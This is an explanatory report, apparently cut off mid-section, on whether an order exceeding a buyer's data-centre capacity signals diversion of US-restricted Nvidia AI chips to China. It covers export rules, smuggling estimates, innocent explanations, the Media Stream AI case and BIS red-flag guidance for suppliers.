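# Whether a buyer's computing infrastructure can serve as evidence of diversion risk for restricted AI chips

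## What is AI chip diversion, and who is in a position to notice it?

AI chip diversion means moving a controlled AI chip to a destination, user or use other than the one declared and allowed. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for training and running AI models. The American company Nvidia designs most of those in use, including the A100, its successor the H100, and the newer Blackwell generation. The United States restricts sales of the most powerful chips to China. Chinese developers still want them, and some reach China through buyers elsewhere, many of them in Southeast Asia.

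Suppliers who do not want to contribute to chip diversion have to look for warning signs, and one of these is a capacity mismatch. This occurs when a company orders more chips than it can show it is able to house, power, cool or use. AI servers are heavy, give off a lot of heat and draw a great deal of electricity, so an honest buyer needs somewhere suitable to run them. If the order exceeds the buyer's demonstrated capacity, a supplier may reasonably wonder whether the chips are going somewhere else. Noticing the mismatch requires information about both the order and the buyer's facilities.

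### What the controls cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces US export controls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the world's computing power, reports in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that the early measures against China covered chipmaking equipment and named companies such as Huawei. In October 2022 the Commerce Department extended controls to every advanced chip above certain thresholds for how fast it computes and exchanges data with other chips. The A100 and H100 both exceeded these thresholds.

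Nvidia responded by making weaker chips that it could lawfully sell in China, first the A800 and H800 and later the H20, and they sold well. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* estimates that China legally received roughly one million Nvidia chips in 2024, most of them H800s and H20s. An Nvidia chip in a Chinese data centre is therefore not in itself a sign of smuggling, because its legality depends on the model and when it was exported. Nvidia (2025) reported that on 9 April 2025 the US government told the company it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. Sending an H20 to Shanghai without a licence was legal in March of that year but would have been a violation in May. The government lifted the H20 restriction in July. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the stronger H200 in exchange for a 25% payment, according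 to Reuters' *Warren Wants Jensen Huang to Testify on H200 Sales to China* (2025).

The official purpose of the controls is strategic. Feith, a former White House official, defended them in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (2026) as a way to preserve American technological, economic and national-security advantages. Senator Elizabeth Warren made the military point more bluntly at a later hearing, saying that no American she had met wanted the Chinese military to use American AI technology against the United States (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

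Diversion covers more than smuggling chips across the Chinese border. McGuire (2026) explains in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the Commerce Department extended the controls in October 2023 to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. A server can therefore be diverted without leaving Malaysia if its Malaysian buyer is a front for a Chinese company. Remote access differs from diversion because the Chinese company never possesses the chips, but rents time on them abroad and uses them over a network. American rules generally permitted this until November 2026, when a new rule barred China from renting large quantities of the chips it may not buy.

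### From Nvidia to the data centre

Nvidia mostly sells its chips to computer makers rather than to end users. The computer makers combine the chips with other companies' components and sell the finished machines to data centres or cloud providers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described this arrangement to senators in December 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). Sales often go through distributors as well. Epoch AI estimates that about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue ultimately comes from a handful of very large American companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Those companies clearly have data centres, but it is harder to tell whether the other buyers do, because they are more numerous and much less well known.

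Suppose Nvidia ships a batch of H100s to a server maker such as Dell or Supermicro. Nvidia knows which server maker took the chips and how many. The server maker builds them into servers, typically with eight chips in each, and knows who ordered the servers, who paid and where they were shipped. If the order came from a distributor, though, the server maker may know only what the distributor wrote on a form about the final buyer. The distributor has met the buyer, or at least the buyer's purchasing agent, but earns a commission on the sale.

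The buyer might be a neocloud, a newer company whose main business is renting out AI chips. Many neoclouds use colocation, which means renting space, power and cooling for their own servers in another company's data centre. The landlord of that data centre is the only party that can directly see how many cabinets the tenant has filled, how much electricity they draw, and whether a delivery arrived. But the landlord does not normally know how many chips the tenant ordered. If a tenant buys 10,000 chips and installs 3,000 there, the landlord would not normally know that the other 7,000 exist.

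People at one end of the supply chain know the size of the order, and people at the other end know the size of the facility. Only someone who has both numbers can see a mismatch, so diverters don't need to deceive everyone if the two ends don't share this information.

Nvidia's accounts suggest that an invoice is poor evidence of where goods went. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (Caro, 2026) points out that Nvidia billed $23.7 billion of sales, or 18% of its revenue, to customers in Singapore in fiscal 2025, while shipments to Singapore came to less than 2%. Voronoi (2025), a data-graphics site, gives total revenue for that year, which ended in January 2025, as $130 billion and describes the 2% as a share of that total. On those figures, at least $21 billion of goods billed to Singapore went to other countries. A few quarters later, Singapore's share of billing was 22%, according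 to a filing quoted by Wccftech.

Nvidia attributes those billions to customers centralising their invoicing in Singapore, as many multinational companies do, so it would be a mistake to read them as smuggling. The figures do show that a billing address is close to useless as evidence of where chips are. Nvidia has since switched to counting revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters, which is better for investors but still does not show where the chips are.

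Nvidia also has some information about who receives its chips beyond the customers it sells to directly. In its *Segment Information* for fiscal 2026, Nvidia estimates that 76% of the data-centre revenue from its Taiwan-headquartered customers belongs to end customers in the United States and Europe, so it evidently identifies end customers, at least in aggregate. It also inspects some sites in person. Epoch AI quotes a press account of a $120 million order, arranged by a broker for a Chinese appliance company, that was large enough to trigger a mandatory on-site inspection by Nvidia staff. Epoch AI nonetheless counts the 2,400 chips in that order among those diverted.

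Tracing where chips end up costs money, and the law has put little pressure on companies to do it. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) argue that American chip firms have an incentive to check only enough to avoid legal trouble, since exporters face criminal penalties only for wilful violations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can impose civil penalties without proving that a company knew of a violation, but it has reportedly been reluctant to do so. BIS also has little capacity to do the checking itself. Grunewald and Fist counted six BIS export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia.

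### How many chips reach China

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, and the published totals all come from models. In the most detailed one, Epoch AI estimates with 90% confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. That median would be roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China.

An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing power, so the figure is not a count of chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calculates it by dividing a chip's peak operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. A Blackwell chip counts as more than two H100-equivalents, and an A100 as about a third of one. The unit ignores memory and software, which matter a good deal in practice. Counted in actual chips, Epoch AI's central figure is about 466,000.

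A smuggled chip has to leave the lawful supply chain and then reach a customer in China, so one can estimate the number of smuggled chips from either end. For the supply end, Epoch AI collected cases from indictments and investigative journalism in 2024 and 2025, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling.

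That last adjustment affects the estimate most. Epoch AI assumed a median detection rate of 25%, with a range from 10% to 80%, based partly on what researchers believe about tax evasion and corporate fraud. If the known cases amounted to 100,000 chips, a 25% rate would imply a total of 400,000, a 10% rate a million, and an 80% rate 125,000. Epoch AI admits that there is currently no good way to choose among these rates. The supply-side estimate has a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

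Epoch AI made its estimate from the Chinese end by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. Selling these chips inside China breaks no Chinese law, so dealers can advertise and reporters can find them. Epoch AI assumed that there were between 38 and 150 dealers in 2024, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for chips that bypass dealers. This method gives about 700,000 chips. The headline figure combines this estimate with the one from the supply end, which gets more weight.

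The rough agreement between the two halves may be less reassuring than it looks, because both draw on some of the same press reports. Two cases, Supermicro and a Singapore-based cloud company called Megaspeed, account for about nine-tenths of the computing power in the case list. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations on the list. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that it diverted nothing.

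Other estimates are similar but not fully independent. Grunewald and Fist's median estimate was around 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, and Epoch AI based the Chinese half of its model on their work. Trade statistics provide more independent evidence. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. One would expect this gap if shippers hid the destination from Malaysian officials but had no need to hide the goods from Chinese ones, though customs figures also disagree for ordinary reasons.

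The total is probably in the hundreds of thousands of chips, though this estimate could be off by a factor of two or three in either direction. How the chips are spread among buyers may matter more to a supplier than the total. Examining the premises of very large buyers is worthwhile if most diverted computing power passes through a few of them, as the case list suggests. If it instead passes through dealers who handle two or three hundred chips at a time, few of those orders would strain the capacity of a buyer's building. The case list probably exaggerates the share that passes through very large buyers, because large schemes are easier for prosecutors and reporters to find.

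### Huang's two statements

On 17 May 2025, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said in Taipei that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. He argued that the hardware is too large to smuggle easily and that customers know the rules and monitor themselves, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia CEO Sees No Evidence of AI Chip Diversion Into China* (2025). Nvidia's flagship product at the time was a cabinet that held up to 72 AI chips and weighed nearly two tons.

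On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee under oath that he now believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips inside. He also maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). His explanation was that the supply chain is too complicated to track, according to AP's *Jensen Huang concedes that Nvidia chips have been smuggled as part of* (2026).

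Between the two statements, federal prosecutors charged Supermicro's co-founder and two others with conspiring to smuggle about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Huang responded that Nvidia insists on compliance from its partners and urged Supermicro to do better, according to Tom's Hardware's *After $2.5 billion Supermicro smuggling bust, Nvidia CEO urges company to fix*. Even in May 2025, the denial was hard to reconcile with the public record. A month later, Grunewald and Fist counted six news outlets with independent evidence of large-scale smuggling during 2024.

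The hardware's two-ton weight is a weak argument that it can't be smuggled, since freight companies move heavier things every day and Chinese dealers have told reporters about servers shipped under labels for tea or toys. The complexity of the supply chain is a better argument that a chip designer could miss diversion, because the chain does hide the end user, though chip designers also have an interest in believing this. McGuire, who thinks the hearings pointed to a massive compliance failure inside Nvidia, notes that Huang would not tell senators how many chips had gone to Megaspeed.

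The point about weight is still useful. A two-ton cabinet needs floor space and enough power to run it, and a buyer who intends to use it should be able to say where it will go.

### Three things a buyer may lack

A buyer's "capacity" covers several things. The most concrete is a facility, meaning a building, owned or rented, with the space, power and cooling for the servers on order. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege that the company taking delivery lacked the capacity "to store or use" what it bought. A buyer can have a suitable building and still lack the organisation to use the chips, meaning engineers who can run them, customers or projects that need them, and money to keep operating. McGuire's description of Megaspeed in late 2023 mainly concerns this lack of organisation: no customers, no experience of running a cloud or data-centre business, and $5.7 million in cash at the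 end of the year.

A buyer may also have no record of buying AI chips. This gap is the easiest to spot, because a supplier can search its own sales records, but every new company has it. Checking the organisation takes more effort, since it involves reviewing accounts and customer contracts and talking to the people who will operate the machines. Checking the facility requires someone to examine the lease and power contract or visit the site.

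An infrastructure check is any step that tests whether the declared facility exists and can run the ordered chips. It gives only indirect evidence about anything else. A two-month-old company with no engineers and no previous purchases could pass by signing a colocation lease.

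## Why does an order beyond a buyer's capacity suggest diversion, and when is it innocent?

Suppose a company orders 1,000 H100s, but the only premises it can show the supplier are a small office. This is suspicious mostly for economic reasons. AI chips are expensive and earn nothing until they are running, so a buyer with nowhere to run them either will lose a lot of money or has another plan. It might plan to resell them, since Chinese companies that cannot lawfully get the chips are keen to buy them.

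### What idle chips cost

The Chinese appliance company's $120 million order for 2,400 H100s works out at $50,000 a chip, including its share of the server. In early September 2026, an H100 rented for $3.28 an hour on the trading platform Ornn, according to the Korean reporter 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. The title of EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a lower figure for actual transactions in mid-October. At those rates, a chip rented every hour of the year brings in between $24,000 and $29,000. A buyer who leaves 1,000 H100s in their boxes for a year therefore gives up as much as $29 million in revenue, more than half of what the chips cost at the price in that order. The lost profit is smaller, because chips go unrented part of the time and their owner pays for electricity and staff.

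Chips also lose resale value in storage. National Law Review cites reports of H100 systems trading at less than half the price of new ones by their third year. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton's technology-policy centre (CITP), estimates a chip's useful life at one to three years. That estimate is based partly on wear from heat and electrical stress, which a chip in storage avoids. But it is also based on obsolescence, and a stored chip still becomes obsolete as faster ones are released. Nvidia's GB200, for example, runs trained models four to five times faster than the H100.

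How fast AI chips lose value is disputed. A writer quoted by Fortune (2026) argues that AI hardware is worth little after about three years, although the largest cloud companies spread its cost over five or six. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* argues instead that older chips move to less demanding work and still find buyers. Recent prices give this argument some support. The H100's price in September was 22% higher than a month earlier, and Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports that CoreWeave, a large American neocloud, has rented out its A100s into 2029.

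An order beyond a buyer's capacity is suspicious whether or not chips lose value quickly. If they do, the buyer's investment shrinks while they sit in storage. Chips that hold their value do so because people will pay to use them, and a buyer who stores them forgoes that rent. This reasoning is weaker for a speculator who expects prices to rise or a seller with stock that nobody wants, since both would have a commercial reason to hold chips.

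### From idle chips to diverted ones

A buyer that cannot run its chips at the declared site might run them somewhere else, run them later, or sell them. Selling them is often lawful. SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026) reports that a company opened a marketplace for second-hand Nvidia chips in July 2026. So even if a buyer's inability to use the chips suggests that it will pass them on, the claim that the next owner will be someone the rules exclude needs separate support.

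Chinese demand is part of the reason a buyer might order more chips than it can use and divert the rest. Grunewald and Fist found that only two of 22 notable AI models developed entirely in China by 2025 had been trained on Chinese chips. They also estimated in mid-2025 that the best restricted chip was about seven times as good for training as the best one China could lawfully import, though permission to sell the H200 has since narrowed that gap. Smugglers do not seem to charge a large premium, since reported prices in China were not much above American ones, but they make up for it in volume. Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers in three large cases in 2024 together earned more than the $55 million BIS had for enforcement that year.

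A supplier should worry when a buyer claims to be the end user but lacks the means to use the chips it orders. A company that plans to resell chips lawfully has no reason to hide that. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) suggests that sellers ask customers what they will do with the chips, and the possible answers include keeping them in stock and reselling them to a named customer.

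### A missing building and a missing business

BIS lists the lack of a facility and the lack of a relevant business as separate warning signs. It gives mail centres and freight forwarders as examples of recipients whose work does not call for large numbers of AI chips. BIS's older general advice to exporters, *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, gives the example of a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers.

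Having no AI business is a stronger sign of diversion than owning no data centre, because many honest companies rent data centre space. It is much harder to think of an honest company that wants 1,000 H100s for its own use but has no researchers, customers or software to run, and no signed plan to acquire any of them.

A business is also harder to fake. In the $120 million case, as Grunewald and Fist recount, the broker helped the Chinese company set up a Malaysian shell company with a website and an email address. He then rented space in a Malaysian data centre to hold the chips for a few weeks, in case Nvidia's staff came to inspect. A shell company costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days to create. Hiring engineers and serving paying customers for a year costs far more, although a large enough diverter may do it and divert only part of what it buys.

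The same paper mentions an Indian pharmaceutical company through which, according to Bloomberg, nearly 9,000 AI chips worth $300 million reached Russia in six months. Drug companies use AI to look for new medicines, so a modest order from one would be unremarkable. But a supplier would need to know what research required $300 million of chips, which it could not have learned by touring the company's buildings.

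A missing facility is easier to establish, however, because a site either has enough electricity for the servers or does not, whereas a well-spoken founder can persuade a supplier that the business is legitimate. It therefore makes sense for the supplier to check the facility first, provided it does not stop there. If a buyer that claims to be the end user cannot name any site, even after the supplier has asked, its account of the order is false or at best premature.

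### Honest buyers with nowhere obvious to put the chips

The simplest innocent explanation is colocation, in which a buyer houses its chips in another company's data centre. *Lenovo builds 'sovereign' AI cluster with Sharon AI* (Gliddon, 2026) reports that the computer maker Lenovo agreed in March 2026 to deliver a cluster of 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips to Sharon AI, an Australian neocloud. The cluster is housed in a Melbourne data centre owned by another company, NEXTDC. A supplier who searched property records for Sharon AI's name would not find that building, yet nothing is wrong. The supplier, the buyer and the site are all public, and *Sharon AI deploying massive NVIDIA B200 cluster* (Bushell-Embling, 2026) quotes Sharon AI's chief executive on the arrangement.

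The buyer's contract with its landlord would confirm colocation. It should state how much power the buyer has reserved and from what date, because a landlord can truthfully vouch for a buyer that has room for only a tenth of its order. The supplier should also check with the landlord directly, since a buyer could forge a lease. BIS recommends asking the data centre for a signed attestation that the buyer may operate there and that the site can run that type of server.

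Other buyers have a site but no electricity yet. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast in late 2025 that he had "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", according to TechRadar. He blamed a shortage of "warm shells", or finished data-centre buildings ready for hardware. Redmond Magazine's *Generation AI* (2025) suggests the remark may explain Microsoft's slower construction earlier that year. If one of the world's largest data-centre operators can misjudge when its power will arrive, a smaller company can too. Chips and grid connections come from different suppliers on different schedules, so a buyer who waits for power before ordering may then have to wait for chips.

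A grid-connection agreement with a date would confirm this explanation, as would a letter from the electricity company together with a construction contract. The supplier should also ask where the chips will be in the meantime and check their serial numbers in person. It could also deliver the chips in batches as the power comes on. An honest buyer might object to losing its place in the queue, but it would avoid paying for hardware it could not yet use.

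Resellers buy chips to sell rather than to run, and they can end up with more stock than they wanted. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported in late November 2026 that a sudden surplus had appeared after years of seemingly insatiable demand. A reseller's full warehouse may therefore reflect a month of poor sales rather than diversion.

Resale is the innocent explanation that is hardest to tell apart from diversion, because an honest reseller and a diverter both take delivery and sell to someone else. A distribution agreement helps if the manufacturer confirms it, and so do stock records that list each serial number. The next customer's name and address are the most useful evidence, because the supplier can then check whether that company has the capacity to run the chips. If the reseller has no customer yet, the supplier can require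 it to name one before shipping the chips.

New neoclouds resemble shell companies on paper, since both are recently incorporated, with few staff and no purchase history. BIS tells sellers to treat it as a warning sign if a customer received no advanced chips before October 2022, and suggests checking whether the company was incorporated after that date. Every AI company founded since then fits that description. The strongest argument for these newcomers is that they need chips to win customers, so they have no customers to show a seller before the chips arrive.

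Some buyers do sign customers early, and the contract is then good evidence. The Datatech Times' *Alpha Compute signs $81.7m GPU lease for Missouri B300 cluster* (2026), drawn from a company announcement, describes a four-year deal for 592 of Nvidia's B300 chips. A supplier can check such a contract by comparing its price with market rates. This one comes to about $138,000 a chip, or $3.94 an hour, while the older B200 was renting for $6.75 in September. The four-year commitment could explain the discount, but a price ten times the market rate, or a tenth of it, would warrant further checks. Alpha Compute's customer is itself an AI marketplace, so the contract shows demand for the chips but not who will end up using them. Loan agreements also help, because a lender has its own reasons to check that the business exists.

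Universities buy large computers rarely, often with a single grant, so a university may have no record of buying AI chips and may still need to rewire its machine room. A supplier could confirm the purpose and funding from the grant's award letter, and the plans for the room from a letter by the university's facilities department. Many universities also have to publish their tenders, so the supplier can check the order against a public record as well as the documents the buyer provides.

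Companies in countries new to AI may have the hardest time showing that a large order is innocent. BIS advises exporters to be wary when a product does not fit the technical level of the destination country, such as chipmaking equipment bound for a country without an electronics industry. That advice suits equipment that depends on a local industry, but a data centre mainly needs power, cooling and a network connection, which a country can acquire quickly. The Datatech Times' *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN bring MI355X GPU cluster live in Saudi Arabia* (2026), for example, reports that the Saudi company HUMAIN and two American suppliers have switched on a cluster there and aim for up to one gigawatt of capacity by 2030.

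Grunewald and Fist applied the same kind of reasoning to Southeast Asia. Only 300 AI companies started there between 2013 and 2024, compared with 394 in Germany, so they inferred that a fair share of the Nvidia chips sold through Singapore were bound for China. They may be right, but the number of companies is a poor measure of demand, since one large data centre can use more chips than a hundred start-ups. It also can't show whether a particular buyer is diverting chips. For a company in such a country, the best evidence that an order is legitimate is a power contract for a named site, confirmed by a partner or government department that the supplier contacts independently.

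### Media Stream AI

Missing infrastructure can also mean that a company never bought the chips it claims to have, rather than that it is an honest newcomer or a smuggler. Media Stream AI, a company in Manchester, said that it had bought 10,000 AI chips from Lenovo and had data centres running in several British cities. Lenovo says it has never sold the company any. *He says he’s built ‘sovereign AI’ data centres across the UK* (2026), an investigation by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (TBIJ) with a local newspaper, could not find the data centres.

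The company's showpiece was a £50 million site in Salford. A reporter found an empty one-storey building there, on the market as a shop. Manchester Mill's *Is Chris Kenna Manchester’s first AI billionaire in the making* reports that the receptionist next door had never heard of the company, and the council had received no relevant planning application. The founder, Chris Kenna, replied that contractors were building the data centre elsewhere as portable units and that it would open in two months. An industry expert told TBIJ that even portable units would need to be on site by then for weeks of testing.

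Kenna also said Salford would hold only 70 chips and most of the 10,000 would go to Dundee. Reporters who visited the Dundee site unannounced found an unoccupied warehouse. The company said nobody had been there that day. The expert estimated that a project on this scale would cost £185–300 million to build, plus another £450 million for the chips and other equipment. Kenna claimed to have contracts worth more than $1 billion, but as evidence he sent details of a non-binding agreement.

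A hurried supplier might have accepted several things as confirmation. Lenovo had admitted the company to a programme for AI innovators, and two Lenovo managers spoke at its launch, which the accounting firm KPMG hosted. Baxtel's *MSAI*, an entry in an industry directory, lists the Salford site as under construction and gives it an energy-efficiency rating. Prolific North had earlier relayed the company's statement that it would build Jamaica's first AI data centre under an agreement with the government. All of this came from the company's own announcements or from people who were willing to believe them.

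The investigation found no evidence of smuggling, and if Lenovo is right, there were no chips to smuggle. Exaggeration explains the facts well enough, and other companies exaggerate too. Prolific North's *£8.2bn Scottish datacentre development running out of steam?* (2026) reports that a Guardian investigation found the developers of a huge data centre in rural Scotland had misrepresented their plans to power it.

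If Media Stream AI had really ordered 10,000 chips, a supplier would have seen much the same signs as with a front company. It should have refused to ship without concluding that the buyer was a smuggler. The supplier might have been able to tell the two apart by payment, since a company that exaggerates its funding will probably struggle to pay, whereas a front company can pay with its hidden customer's money. BIS treats an offer of cash for a very expensive item that buyers normally finance as a warning sign. A supplier should therefore worry more about an unknown company with an empty building and £450 million ready to spend than about one whose payment never arrives.

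### How far a mismatch should raise suspicion

Whether a capacity mismatch makes diversion likely depends on how common diverters are. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 new buyers (2%) are diverters, and that 70% of diverters and 10% of other buyers show a mismatch. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. The mismatch would flag 14 diverters and 98 other buyers, so the probability that a flagged buyer is a diverter would be 14/112, or 12.5%.

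So the mismatch raises the probability of diversion about sixfold. Seven out of eight flagged buyers are still honest, because although honest buyers show mismatches much less often than diverters, there are far more of them.

The supplier then asks all 112 flagged buyers for a lease or a power contract. Suppose 80% of the diverters and 10% of the honest buyers in this group cannot produce either. On average, that is 11.2 diverters and 9.8 honest buyers, so a flagged buyer without these documents has about a 53% probability of being a diverter. For a flagged buyer who produces one, the probability falls to about 3%, still slightly above the initial 2% because some diverters also have these documents.

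About 0.7% of buyers who show no mismatch are diverters. That rate is low, but the group includes 6 of the original 20 diverters, and the supplier has no reason to question any of them.

The table keeps the same assumptions and changes only the share of diverters among new buyers. Each figure is the probability that a buyer in that position is a diverter.

| Diverters among new buyers | No mismatch | Mismatch | Mismatch, documents produced | Mismatch, no documents |
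|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.2% | 3.4% | 0.8% | 22% |
| 2% | 0.7% | 12.5% | 3.1% | 53% |
| 5% | 1.7% | 27% | 7.6% | 75% |
| 10% | 3.6% | 44% | 15% | 86% |
| 20% | 7.7% | 64% | 28% | 93% |

Published estimates of smuggling can't be used to pick the correct row, because they count chips, not buyers. If a few very large diverters account for most smuggled chips, the share of buyers who divert could be tiny even though the share of chips diverted is substantial. The right row also differs by supplier. A company that sells directly to American universities probably belongs near the top of the table, and one that sells through distributors to new companies in a known smuggling hub belongs further down.

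The result also depends on how often honest buyers show a mismatch. Colocation and late grid connections might cause 30% of them to show one on first inspection. If 2% of buyers are diverters, a flagged buyer would then have only a 4.5% chance of being one. A supplier can avoid many of these false flags by counting rented space as capacity from the start.

Diverters can also learn what suppliers ask for and rent space in advance. If most did, leaving only 20% of flagged diverters without documents, the chance that a flagged buyer without documents is a diverter would fall from 53% to 22%. The chance for a flagged buyer with documents would rise from 3% to 11%, so a lease would reassure the supplier much less.

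### Does the test favour incumbents?

One objection to this test is that established companies pass it almost automatically. Microsoft can have chips it cannot plug in without being suspected of smuggling, because it has hundreds of other places to put them. A new company with the same problem looks like a front. The disadvantage may grow over time, since a company that gets chips this year will have a purchase history next year. The documents also cost money, since a start-up may have to rent an empty data hall to qualify for chips.

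Under BIS's general guidance, a seller who sees a warning sign must inquire, and may go ahead if the answers explain it. In the illustrative example, a supplier who refused every flagged buyer would turn away 98 honest companies to stop 14 diverters. One who asked for documents first, and refused only buyers who had none, would turn away about 10 honest companies and still stop about 11 of the 14 diverters.

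That answer describes the guidance correctly, but it assumes that suppliers will bother to ask. When chips are scarce, a supplier can refuse a doubtful customer and sell to a familiar one the same day. Grunewald and Fist present this as an advantage, pointing out that Nvidia could redirect sales from risky buyers in Asia to "more trustworthy domestic customers" because American demand is so strong. That may be good for national security, but an honest company in Jakarta would lose its order without having done anything wrong. The surplus of late 2026 gives suppliers more reason to ask before refusing, but also more reason to accept a poor answer.

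Suppliers can keep the test but make it fairer to start-ups. They can list the documents they require before anyone orders, so that a start-up doesn't learn of the requirement after arranging its financing. They can also accept a lease that takes effect only when the chips arrive, so that the start-up doesn't have to rent an empty hall. But the lease should bind the landlord, unlike Media Stream AI's non-binding agreement.

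The complaint also looks different when compared with alternatives such as licensing by country. The American rule of November 2026 requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It exempts qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States, subject to reporting. Nvidia then told partners in Southeast Asia that it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). Nvidia and its partners were still working out how to comply, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026).

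A suspension of that kind stops honest and dishonest buyers alike, whatever buildings they have. With an infrastructure check, a Malaysian start-up that has a signed lease and a power contract can at least set itself apart from a shell company.

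## What do US rules require of a supplier who sees a mismatch?

If a buyer has nowhere to run the chips, US export rules require the seller to find out why before going ahead, but they do not forbid the sale. A seller who ships without a good answer may later be unable to claim that it didn't know the chips were bound for China. This duty rests on general advice that BIS has given exporters since the 1990s and applied to AI chips in May 2025. In November 2026 BIS issued a rule that also requires many sellers to apply for a licence.

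### The duty to inquire

BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance, a supplement to the EAR, gives the example of a bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. Neither the bakery nor the lasers would be suspicious alone, but the seller should notice the mismatch. BIS calls this a red flag, meaning an abnormal circumstance that suggests goods may be going to the wrong use, user or destination. Its other examples include a customer who declines installation included in the price, and one who orders 120-volt equipment for a country that runs on 220 volts.

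A less famous example on the same list is closer to a capacity mismatch. An exporter receives an order for enough parts to service a hundred military or space systems, but knows that the destination country has only two, or none. If it has two, the parts suit the buyer but the quantity is too large. An order for 10,000 AI chips from a company with room for 3,000 is suspicious for the same reason.

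A seller who has seen no red flag may generally rely on what the customer says. BIS states that such a seller has no duty to verify or "go behind" the customer's account unless the EAR expressly require it. Once a red flag appears in the information that reaches the firm, the seller must ask about the end use, the end user and the country of final destination, and then reconsider everything it has learned. If the answers don't explain the red flag, the seller should either drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS, for instance in a licence application, and wait for a response.

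Suppose a server maker receives an order for 250 servers, each with eight H100s, and the buyer has leased space for only 40. The seller asks where the other 210 will go. A second lease would resolve the mismatch if that landlord confirmed it, and so would a smaller delivery. If the buyer says the rest are for a customer it won't name, the red flag remains even though the seller asked about it.

### BIS's guidance on AI chips

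On 13 May 2025 BIS published eleven red flags specific to AI chips and seven due-diligence actions, mainly for new customers and cloud providers. The table shows the ones that bear on a buyer's capacity, with BIS's numbering.

| What the supplier notices | Red flag | Due-diligence action |
|---|---|---|
| No suitable facility | 10: the data centre does not or cannot affirm that it has the power, cooling or space; 5: nobody knows the installation address; 3: the only address is a home | 6: get a written attestation from the data centre, ideally confirmed by a visit or an independent auditor |
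| No relevant business | 6: the recipient's line of work does not normally call for many AI chips | 3: evaluate the end user and the end use |
| Unusual buying history | 1: no advanced chips before October 2022; 2: a significant increase since then | 1: check the date of incorporation |
| A very large facility | None | 7: give extra scrutiny to data centres of 10 megawatts or more |

Red flag 10 is the closest official language comes to describing a capacity mismatch. BIS directs the question at the data centre, which in a colocation deal is the landlord and has less reason to lie than the buyer. The words "does not or cannot affirm" also cover a landlord who fails to reply. They arguably cover a landlord nobody has asked, in which case a seller could not avoid the red flag by not asking. Under the older guidance, a seller who knew nothing about the building had no clear duty to find out.

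The attestation BIS recommends is weaker than the red flag because it covers only the type of server ordered, not the number. A landlord with room for 40 servers could honestly sign it for a buyer who ordered 250, so a supplier who wants to catch a mismatch has to add the quantity to the form.

BIS does consider quantity elsewhere. A home address is a red flag only if the order is too large for personal use. The two flags about buying history are much broader. One applies to every new AI company, and the other probably applies to most established ones, because they have bought far more chips since October 2022. A supplier who took both literally would have to question nearly every serious customer.

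Neither list includes a test of whether the buyer can do AI research. BIS does not suggest asking how many engineers the buyer employs, whether it has ever trained a model, or what data and software it has. The closest item is the advice to check that the buyer's line of business fits the order. A company that calls itself an AI cloud provider appears to pass that check even if it has never had a customer.

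BIS could reasonably leave such a test out, since a neocloud need not do any research. But a supplier who checks only what BIS names will miss evidence of an operating business, which is harder to fake than a lease. BIS describes its list of red flags as non-exhaustive, and questions about staff and customers fit within its advice to evaluate the end user.

BIS says that data centres of 10 megawatts or more, enough for several thousand H100s, deserve additional scrutiny because they could give companies in countries of concern access to many chips for training AI models. The concern here is who will use the chips, whereas a facility that is too small raises doubts about where they will go. A buyer might therefore resolve those doubts by showing the supplier a 20-megawatt hall, but then face questions about its customers. It is also a red flag if a buyer that rents out computing power cannot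 affirm that its users are not headquartered in China.

### When an unexplained mismatch becomes "knowledge"

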